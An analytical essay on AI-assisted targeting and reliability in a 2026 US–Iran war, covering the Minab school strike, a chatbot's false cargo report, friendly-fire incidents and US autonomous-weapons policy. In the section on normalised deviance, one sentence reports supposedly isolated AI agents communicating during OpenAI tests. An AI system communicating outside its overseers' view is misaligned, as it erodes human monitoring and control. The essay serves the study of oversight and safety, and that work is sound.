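On 1 March 2026 by Washington time, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Many people took CENTCOM's phrase to mean missile batteries on the ground.

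If that report is right, IFF is again only part of the explanation. Both types of aircraft carry it, and wrong codes or a malfunction could have left the F-15Es unidentified, but standard Western procedure then requires a pilot to identify a target by sight. The Aviationist infers that the missiles may have been heat-seeking, based on the small explosion and one jet's steady flight. Such missiles would have given the American crews no electronic warning, and so no chance to evade or call for a halt.

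Nobody has publicly settled the cause. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes the account involving a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated. He also reports Iranian pilots' claim that their low-level raid on an American base caused the confusion. That claim suits Iran's interests and is equally hard to check. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the losses as friendly fire without giving a cause, and no final findings had appeared by early December.

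The reported version would complicate Scharre's warning about copies of a program repeating the same mistake, because a single person can repeat a mistake too. A pilot convinced that a formation is hostile can fire at each aircraft in turn, unless someone else can intervene between shots. Requiring a human decision for every missile is a weak check when the same person makes each decision based on the same belief.

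An American F-16 also went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command blamed another American aircraft in a preliminary assessment, and that the pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet, but investigators have not yet explained why. The Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

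## AI-assisted intelligence and target selection in the 2026 Iran war

The crews in the shootdowns had to identify a moving aircraft within minutes. Officers planning an air campaign should have far more time to find a mistake, because they choose many of their targets well in advance from intelligence records, and buildings do not move. American officers had such time in two cases during the 2026 war with Iran. They did not catch the mistake before they struck a school in Minab, but they did catch a chatbot's error that had prompted plans to board a Chinese ship.

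### From intelligence records to ranked targets

Maven began as software that recognised objects in drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the colonel behind the project wanted a digital map of the whole battlefield with AI built in. The military services already had such maps on many separate platforms, and the idea was controversial within Maven's own team.

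The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of this idea. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that combines data from different sources and supports decisions. During the campaign, the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. A high priority means that a target matters if its record is correct, but it is not evidence that the record is correct.

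Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces reportedly struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A suggested target still needs approval, so the number suggested and the number struck measure different things.

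Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes a six-phase cycle in which people approve targets. A commander states the aims, and staff develop and prioritise targets and then match weapons to them. The commander decides what to strike, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. While developing a target, officers must confirm that it is a lawful military objective. Under doctrine, they should use current intelligence from all sources and not simply accept a database label. Military lawyers at each level of command also review the targets.

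Target vetting, an optional step, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Software can speed up the listing and ranking of targets without removing anyone's approval, but approvers will then receive more targets in the same time.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building in Minab, in southern Iran, once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The Guards' navy still used buildings on the rest of the block.

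The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, kept listing the school as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry.

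US Central Command (CENTCOM) then used the DIA's outdated information to create coordinates for the strike, as CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported in March. Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date.

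| Point in the chain | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Site record | The building's conversion by 2016 | The DIA kept the military label |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | A link to the target database | The note stayed in a separate tool |
| Later reviews | A comparison with the note or with images | Nobody updated the entry |
| Target development | A check against current images | Officers reportedly made coordinates without one |
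| Warnings of old data | A fresh look at the site | Commanders bypassed the warnings |
| Target vetting | A check of the underlying intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Legal review | Independent evidence of the building's use | A review based on the DIA's label would not have found the error |

The chain had many checks, but several relied on the same record, so an outdated map produced a common-mode failure. Even a lawyer who applied the rules perfectly to the DIA's entry would have approved a strike on a school.

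The age of the images only partly explains the error. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that officers had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. The fence, the public entrances and the play area already existed by then, so although a current image would have been better, someone who looked closely at the old one would probably have had reason to doubt the label.

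On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, three Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether officers reassessed the target between missiles or had programmed all three in advance. Either way, after the first impact there was evidence that the building was a school, but it would have had to reach the people controlling the missiles within minutes.

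Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor announced a total of 156 in April, counting 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Iranian state media had reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. Michigan Public (2026) and Just Security give at least 165. Lawfare, a website on national security law, gives at least 175, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, gives nearly 200.

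The prosecutor's figure is probably the most reliable of these because it is itemised, and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the toll. Bloomberg's count of 123 children is also close to the prosecutor's 120 pupils.

### Old error or new haste

Early speculation blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. A public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon days earlier had drawn attention to Claude. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejects the AI explanation, and RUSI likewise attributes the strike to faulty historical data. Lawfare argues that the problem was the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI.

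The DIA's entry was wrong years before the war, which supports this view. The American military made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. The official target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

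Nobody caught the old error in 2026. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets and repeatedly prompted users to verify old intelligence again. If these accounts are correct, an outdated record put the school on the target list, and it stayed there because commanders were rushing.

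Haste was avoidable, because the United States helped to choose when the war began. If comparing one fixed site with a recent image takes 20 minutes, a thousand sites would take about 333 hours, which 42 analysts could complete in an eight-hour shift. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly how thoroughly.

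Those 42 analysts would also need the right training, and the Pentagon may not have had enough people with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Michigan Public also reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

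It is harder to show that AI caused the rush. Hurried commanders might have ignored the same warnings on a list compiled by hand. But software that suggests more targets gives them more chances to approve a bad one. For example, if one record in 1,000 wrongly labelled a civilian building as military, a longer target list would probably contain more of these errors.

| Targets struck | Share of wrong records that checks catch | Expected strikes on wrongly labelled buildings |
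|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 90% | 0.65 |
| 13,000 | 90% | 1.3 |
| 13,000 | 50% | 6.5 |

Doubling the number of targets doubles the expected mistakes, and the weaker checks multiply them by a further five, for a tenfold increase overall. These numbers are invented and are not evidence of what happened in Iran, but they illustrate how both explanations of Minab can be true. AI can contribute to more wrong strikes even if every record is as accurate as before.

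The ignored warnings also make it harder to explain Minab simply as automation bias. The commanders overruled a software warning, which is the opposite of trusting a machine too much. However, staff can accept a program's list of targets and still disregard its warnings about them. They may have taken the warnings less seriously if a large share of the targets carried one, which is plausible in a database where some Syrian target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

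### Findings the Pentagon has not released

According to the Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, normally follows a noteworthy strike, but CNN's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered it.

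A general from outside CENTCOM led a separate investigation and submitted initial findings in April. CENTCOM kept the findings and let only a handful of officers see details from the interviews, although it was still bombing Iran and could have used them to avoid other mistakes. A US official gave Cohen a different account, saying that the military intended the independent investigation to replace the third stage and that the delay since April came from the need to examine failures going back years. Independence is a good reason not to have CENTCOM investigate itself, but it does not explain why officers choosing targets could not learn which databases had failed.

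Bloomberg published the most recent account of the unreleased investigation's findings on 15 October. According to DeCamp's summary of that account, the investigation found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

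The finding about AI conflicts with the early reports that cleared AI of blame, but its implications depend on what the staff relied on AI to do. If Maven only ranked a list that already contained the school, better data would have been the main remedy. If officers assumed that the software had verified the list, they skipped a check because they had the tool. Just Security suggested this in the spring, writing that AI may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

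Most of the changes that followed have added more AI. Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag differences for human review. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an AI agent initiative, which The Decoder describes as a move in this direction. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that Maven now includes Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI.

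Comparing records with maps would have had a good chance of finding the school, which had had an online presence for years. A different language model would not help if it read the same outdated entry. Unless an accurate flag also keeps the target off the list until somebody resolves it, it is only an alert, like the messages that Knight Capital's staff overlooked in 2012. Before Minab, commanders already had alerts that they could bypass.

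### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military caught a false report that AI had helped to produce. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a document that circulated across the military in the spring and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

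A newsletter by Brittiney V (2026), *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public shipping data with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report.

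Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Somebody found the error in the report before the boarding took place. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a mistaken boarding with a protest, but the two countries would have faced a dangerous confrontation.

The analyst's trust in the chatbot is a plain case of automation bias. The people who read the report later made a different mistake. Apparently nothing told them that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and they trusted a familiar format that normally meant an analyst had checked the contents. The format may have worked much like the "accepted" label in Vaid's experiments with AI agents.

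A general warning about AI would therefore have done little for these readers, who needed to know which sentence came from a chatbot and what evidence it had used. Warnings had existed for some time. In *The Dangers of Overreliance*, Clark (2025), a former intelligence officer for special operations units, cautioned against relying too heavily on such tools.

Figures for a model's accuracy can also mislead the people who use it. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are too old to describe current models, and they measure image recognition, not the reading of a cargo manifest. More relevant here, the same article reports that an experimental Air Force targeting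 program in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. An analyst can allow for a tool's frequent mistakes only if the tool reports less confidence in them than in its correct answers.

### Which buffer worked

Somebody traced the claim about the ship back to its source before the boarding party acted on it, which was possible because the operation was slow. Sailors and aircraft need time to reach a ship, and commanders can recall them, just as the bomber crews of 1980 could switch off their engines. A missile fired because of the same report would have left no time to check the claim and could not have been recalled.

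Accounts do not establish who found the error or why that person looked. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst but does not make clear whether this was the same analyst who had used the chatbot. Why the person looked matters for judging both theories. If a required check of sources exposed the mistake, the organisation had a buffer that would probably work again, but if one person happened to be curious, the outcome depended on luck, as Sagan argued about the nuclear false alarms.

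CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, and the published accounts do not name the ship or the chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that older, cheaper chatbots are especially prone to false answers, but without the model's name, outsiders cannot tell whether a better one would have avoided the error. It is also unclear how long the report circulated before somebody checked it. That interval makes up most of the time taken to correct the error, and outsiders would need to know it to judge how close the military came to boarding.

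One close call is also weak evidence of how many false reports go unnoticed. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. That would make errors hard to count. A mistake about a nuclear cargo also attracts scrutiny that an error in a routine report would not.

### Two tests of the theories

The Minab strike does not fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident, because auditors had described the weaknesses of the target database six years earlier. The New York Times (2026) reported that the error did not surprise current and former officials. The sequence was also simple, since an old record supplied the coordinates for a missile. The error came from a missing connection between two databases rather than an unexpected connection.

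A normal accident theorist could answer that the number of checks was part of the problem. Each reviewer may have assumed that another had verified the building, which is the shirking Sagan describes in redundant systems. This is plausible, and the official's remark about failures in many layers gives it some support. But reviewers can rely on each other too much in any bureaucracy, even a simple, slow one.

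The ship incident is closer to Perrow's idea of complexity. The report combined public data, secret intercepts and a chatbot's output into a conclusion whose origin readers could not see. They had to infer the state of the evidence from the finished text, much as operators at Three Mile Island inferred a valve's position from a light. However, the chatbot's error was of a familiar kind, and the process was loosely coupled because commanders could still wait. On Perrow's chart, such a system would be expected to produce surprises but leave enough time to recover from them, which matches what happened.

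The military had slack in both cases but used it differently. Before the Minab strike, it had years to correct one entry and, according to CNN, clear warnings to do so. With the ship, it had much less time and apparently no warning that a chatbot was involved, but somebody checked. This comparison favours the high-reliability view that people's habits matter more than the time available, though it rests on a single case of each outcome. It also supports Wolf's finding from the refineries that management can tighten coupling, since the strike on the school could have waited another day but hurried staff treated it as urgent.

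Secrecy after the Minab strike fits the normal accident school's predictions better than those of the high-reliability school. Sagan expected blame and secrecy to keep organisations from learning, and CENTCOM restricted interviews that could have helped its own officers. The DIA had an added reason for caution, because its previous director lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. On the carriers the Berkeley group studied, by contrast, the Navy rewarded sailors who reported unwelcome facts.

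### Approval with less time to check

Commanders approved the strike on Minab, so a rule that humans must make the final decision would not have prevented it. The outcome depended on how much they could examine before deciding. The times below are rough assumptions for a fixed building, but they show which checks staff skip first when they are in a hurry.

| Time for each target | What an approver could do | Likely effect at Minab |
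|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Read the database entry | None, because the entry was wrong |
| 10 minutes | Open a recent satellite image as well | Would probably have raised doubts about the building |
| 1 hour | Search separate intelligence tools | Could have found the analyst's note from 2019 |
| 1 day | Ask an analyst for a fresh assessment | Would very probably have identified the school |

An approver who has only a minute will keep the quickest check, reading the entry, but that check relies entirely on the record it is supposed to test. An inspector who only counted approvals would not notice the problem.

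Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator, to protect civilians. A quick approval can still be useful if the operator is watching live video of the target, as the American crew over Kosovo was when a church steeple came into view. But an officer who approves coordinates from a database doesn't see the building unless someone takes the time to open a picture of it.

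## Which reliability practices work at machine speed

Officers who choose targets in advance can make time to check them. When an automated system chooses the target, the engagement (the period from that choice until the weapon takes effect) may last only seconds. If so, people have to do nearly all the work that reliability requires before or after the engagement.

### Before, during and after an engagement

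All five practices can take some form at every stage, but during a fast engagement they consist mostly of software and rehearsed reactions, which people must prepare in advance.

| Practice | Before | During, with seconds to act | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff study near misses and plant faults in exercises | Software flags abnormal readings | Staff report errors, including harmless ones |
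| Reluctance to simplify | Engineers choose sensors that fail for different reasons | Software compares the sensors and holds fire if they disagree | Investigators test several explanations |
| Sensitivity to operations | The outgoing watch tells the next one what is broken | The display shows which data are missing or old | Analysts replay the logs |
| Commitment to resilience | Crews rehearse with some equipment switched off | The system drops to a more limited mode | Crews recall weapons and make repairs |
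| Deference to expertise | Specialists set the rules for firing and stopping | Anyone can halt the system | People who know the equipment lead the inquiry |

Deference to expertise changes the most at machine speed. A carrier crew can pass a decision to whoever knows most, but nobody can find that person in five seconds. Specialists have to write their judgement into the firing rules months earlier, without knowing what a particular crew will see. This is the kind of centralisation that worried Perrow. The right to halt remains more useful because people can use it without diagnosing the problem, though a weapon that fires several times a second will fire again before anyone can react.

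Machine speed weakens preoccupation with failure the least, since most of this practice takes place between engagements. In 2003 the US Army had ten days between the Patriot attack on a British Tornado and the one on an American F/A-18. In ten days, people can investigate, warn other crews and restrict automatic firing. But they get that chance only if weapons fail one at a time. If one flaw makes a thousand drones fail within the same hour, staff will learn of it too late to prevent the other failures.

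### People and AI as one organisation

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI must together form a high-reliability organisation wherever errors could be catastrophic. He wants the software to take part in the five practices. It would watch its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models to make it less likely that one model's mistake decides the outcome. It would also record what it and each operator are good at, and send problems to the right person.

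Software can do the watching and comparing during a fast engagement, but a person needs time to understand any problem sent to them. The proposal to refer problems to people therefore suits target planning better than missile defence.

Dietterich also wants AI to look for overconfidence, complacency and hubris in the team, and to have the power to halt operations when it finds them. A simpler check might have helped on the Vincennes, where a petty officer called out that an airliner was descending while the ship's computers recorded it climbing. Present-day software could compare the spoken report with the radar data and flag the contradiction, which is much easier than detecting hubris. A program that can stop a defence is also one more part that can fail, and an enemy who learns what triggers it will try to set it off.

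He also recommends not deploying AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. His example is South Wales Police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They found 234 people with outstanding warrants but also got 2,451 false alarms, about 91 per cent of all alerts. Officers at an event could plausibly check every match, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do so while facing somebody believed to be armed.

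This rule suits weapons that a commander can choose not to send, such as a drone that hunts for radars, but it is harder to apply to a ship's last defence against missiles, because the ship may sink without it. Reliability can also lapse. Dietterich cites Scharre's account of the US Navy adopting high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes disaster, yet one of those cruisers, the Gettysburg, shot down an American jet in 2024.

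Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, draws a more pessimistic lesson from Perrow. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. Part of his answer is arms control, including international norms that slow the spread of dangerous systems and organised groups of experts who press governments to adopt those norms. This could keep some weapons out of use, whereas Dietterich tries to improve the organisation around a weapon. The two approaches are compatible, since Dietterich also thinks that some organisations should not have the technology.

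### Controls that people set in advance

Designers and commanders have several ways to loosen coupling before an engagement begins.

| Control | How it loosens coupling | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and ammunition | The process ends even if nobody notices the error | Civilians or friendly forces are inside the limits, or decoys use up the ammunition |
| Rate limits | People have longer to correct an error before the next step | A real salvo arrives faster than the weapon may fire |
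| Automatic pauses | The process stops before anyone finds the fault | Designers did not foresee the right trigger, or the enemy sets it off |
| Staged software release | A flaw reaches a few machines while staff can still withdraw it | The flaw stays hidden during the early stages |
| A different sensor or model | A second source can expose the error before the weapon fires | Both sources have the same blind spot |
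| Human approval | Each action waits for a decision | The approver sees the same faulty data or has no time to judge it |

A commander can give a weapon less ammunition than it could carry and confine it to a place where an error would do less harm. Scharre thinks militaries could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully where no civilians are present, such as under the sea.

A limit on the area a weapon may strike does not prevent mistakes about what is inside that area. The missiles that hit the school in Minab would have stayed within almost any such limit, because they went where officers had sent them. Targets can also change after somebody approves them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the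 time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. A short time limit would end the mission, while a wide search area would let the drones choose targets nobody had seen.

Rate limits reduce the number of mistaken shots but also weaken defence against a real attack. If a battery can fire every five seconds and its crew needs a minute to recognise and stop a mistake, it could fire 13 times in that minute, counting the first shot. A limit of one shot every 20 seconds cuts this to four, but if 12 real missiles arrive in the same minute, the battery can fire at only four of them. Separate limits for different kinds of target would reduce this problem. The battery might fire freely at objects on a ballistic path, such as rockets, but only once at an apparent aircraft before needing permission to fire again. That works only if it can tell the two apart, which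 the Patriot that shot down the Tornado failed to do.

How well staged release works depends on how quickly a flaw appears. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed machines almost immediately. But if a flaw appears on average once in 1,000 drone-days, ten drones flying for one day would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while 100 drones flying for ten days would have about a 63 per cent chance. A flaw that appears only when an enemy jams the drones might not show up in either trial. Militaries will have to choose the size and length of trials more often as they write software faster. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

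Designers who add a second sensor must decide what the weapon should do when the two sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor independently mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy 1 per cent of the time and misses a real enemy 5 per cent of the time.

| Rule for firing | Fires at a friendly aircraft | Fails to fire at an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 9.75% |
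| Either is enough | 1.99% | 0.25% |

Neither rule for combining the sensors reduces both kinds of error. A crew with more time can look again when the sensors disagree, and a third source of evidence might then settle the question. So an extra sensor helps most when there is also time to spare.

### A narrow question for the operator

C-RAM, the defence against rockets and mortar shells, relies on human approval in an engagement that lasts seconds. Its operator only has to confirm that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had to judge an unknown aircraft's identity and intentions. Both people and computers can also tell shells from aircraft.

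The computers mark off airspace around friendly aircraft to prevent firing at the wrong aircraft, and the operator's check is a second safeguard. But if both safeguards rely on the same record of friendly aircraft, both could fail to protect an aircraft that is missing from it.

Operators need time to answer even a narrow question. If 20 shells arrive within 30 seconds, an operator who approves each interception has a second and a half per decision. The operator could instead approve one rule for the whole salvo, such as permission to fire at ballistic objects from one direction for the next minute. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the operator then controls the limits of the engagement rather than each shot.

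Human approval can also depend on a policy that commanders can change. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. If a commander under pressure could waive that requirement, a safety assessment that relied on it would no longer apply.

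### Who can call a pause

A market pause works because an exchange, backed by regulators, imposes it on everyone, so no trader can exploit a rival's pause. Opposing armies have no such authority above them. If one side's batteries stop for five seconds when their data look strange, the other side can keep firing, and may learn to produce strange data just before an attack.

Each side therefore has a reason to keep its pauses short and secret, even if both would be safer with longer ones. Governments can agree beforehand on how to call each other in a crisis, but a call takes minutes and works only if each government can stop its own weapons.

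A commander can still act as the regulator within one force. This matters because the Patriots and the Gettysburg attacked aircraft from their own side. A strike group could give every ship and aircraft a signal that blocks fire at one track until somebody checks it. The defence could still engage everything else. Allies have separate commanders, so they would have to agree on the signal and practise it before a war.

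### The cost of waiting

Suppose an alarm is false with probability q. A short delay would expose a false alarm with probability c. An attack on a false alarm costs F, and delay during a real attack costs D. A crew that acts at once has an expected cost of qF. A crew that waits, and then attacks unless it has discovered an error, has an expected cost of

q(1 − c)F + (1 − q)D

Waiting is therefore worthwhile when

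qcF > (1 − q)D

The left side is the expected harm that the delay prevents, and the right side is the expected harm that it causes. The numbers below are invented, with F fixed at 100.

| Case | q | c | D | qcF | (1 − q)D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm in ten is false | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | Wait |
| One alarm in 100 is false | 0.01 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.95 | Act |
| One in ten is false, but the second sensor is broken | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | Act |
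| One in 100 is false, but delay does little harm | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.495 | Wait |

With c at 0.8 and D at 5, the break-even point is a false-alarm probability of about 5.9 per cent. A more accurate system can make it rational to check less. If engineers reduce false alarms from one in ten to one in 100, a crew that weighs the consequences correctly will stop waiting and will question fewer of the remaining false alarms. The number of wrong attacks may still fall, but the organisation loses practice at catching them.

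Here q is the share of alarms that are false. In 2003, 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were mistakes. At that rate, with c at 0.8, waiting would have been better unless the harm from delay, D, exceeded about 18 on this scale. But in the Tornado case IFF did not work, so c was probably low, and the aircraft looked like an incoming missile, so D was high. The soldiers may have had little to gain from waiting. The Army could have changed that beforehand by repairing IFF.

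Reversible steps make delay less dangerous. American bomber crews started their engines during the false alarms of 1980, so commanders could wait for better evidence at less risk. Armour, decoys and spare launchers also reduce the risk of waiting. An enemy can increase that risk by sending many false alarms, teaching crews to wait, and then attacking.

The formula also requires records that organisations often lack. NORAD did not count the false data its computers produced, so its officers could not have calculated q. The harm from a false attack is even harder to estimate when the attack might start a war.

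### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. One of the most useful built-in limits is its requirement that autonomous weapons complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.

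The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, that phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Some flexibility is sensible, since C-RAM and a planned air strike need different checks, but the vagueness makes compliance difficult to test. A more useful rule would state, for each weapon, how much time an approver must have and what evidence they must see.

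On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the order, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision might shorten testing or restrict human judgement over the use of force.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes some of the conditions for reliability. It calls for standard methods of testing AI, an AI test range if Congress provides the money, and training for users. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but sets no time limit for the correction. A weapon that fires every five seconds could meet this definition even if its crew needed ten minutes to stop it.

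Another provision requires the government to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system without official knowledge and approval. This could protect the military from a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, if officials test changes before approving them. But it would also prevent a supplier from quickly switching off a model it had found to be dangerous.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require ways to intervene in or stop a system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. High-reliability theorists would welcome this record, and it could help crews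 estimate q. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

### Independent testing

The Pentagon's January strategy calls for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. Simulators can run that many, but only for situations that programmers have thought to simulate. Testers also have to start again if the next model behaves differently.

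Hegseth's reorganisation in May 2025 cut civilian posts at DOT&E, the independent testing office, from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work. Staff told auditors that they now had more programmes to assess, or programmes in fields they did not know well. One gap was in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can make an autonomous weapon fail.

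The office also oversees fewer weapons. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the congressional auditors at GAO, reports a fall from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before a cut of 90. The difference between 265 and 173 is 92, which is close to 90, so 173 is more likely the number left after the cut. On those figures, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from 2.5 to nearly six, although not every employee assesses weapons.

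Coverage is lowest for the fastest programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office's list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's fast track. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on such programmes. Its staff told GAO (2026) that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some required tests.

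None of this proves that the weapons have become less safe, because the services also test them. But a service that wants a weapon quickly may overlook the same faults as the contractor who built it. An independent tester can catch faults that both miss, as a different type of sensor can. DOT&E, for example, had pointed out problems with Aegis software two years in a row. The Senate draft would give the office more work on autonomous weapons in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

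### Getting used to failures

Organisations can stop worrying about faults that have not yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger accident. Engineers repeatedly found damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets but came to accept it because each flight returned safely. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies her idea to companies that trust unreliable AI output because nothing has gone badly wrong so far. He argues that this happens but does not measure how common it is.

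In several military and AI cases, people noticed a fault and carried on. The Gettysburg's strike group operated for weeks with failing identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. OpenAI's staff saw supposedly isolated agents communicating and let the tests continue. AI makes this habit easy to acquire because a model may fail often in small ways that users learn to work around. They then have no obvious point at which to decide that the failures have become dangerous.

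Dietterich writes that high-reliability organisations treat a period without failures as a sign that people may not be looking hard enough. A military could make this a rule by setting a threshold in advance, such as three identification friend or foe (IFF) failures in a week, at which a ship loses permission to fire automatically at aircraft. Automatic fire would then stop without anyone having to argue for it, and a commander who wanted to continue would have to justify doing so.

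### The case for moving fast

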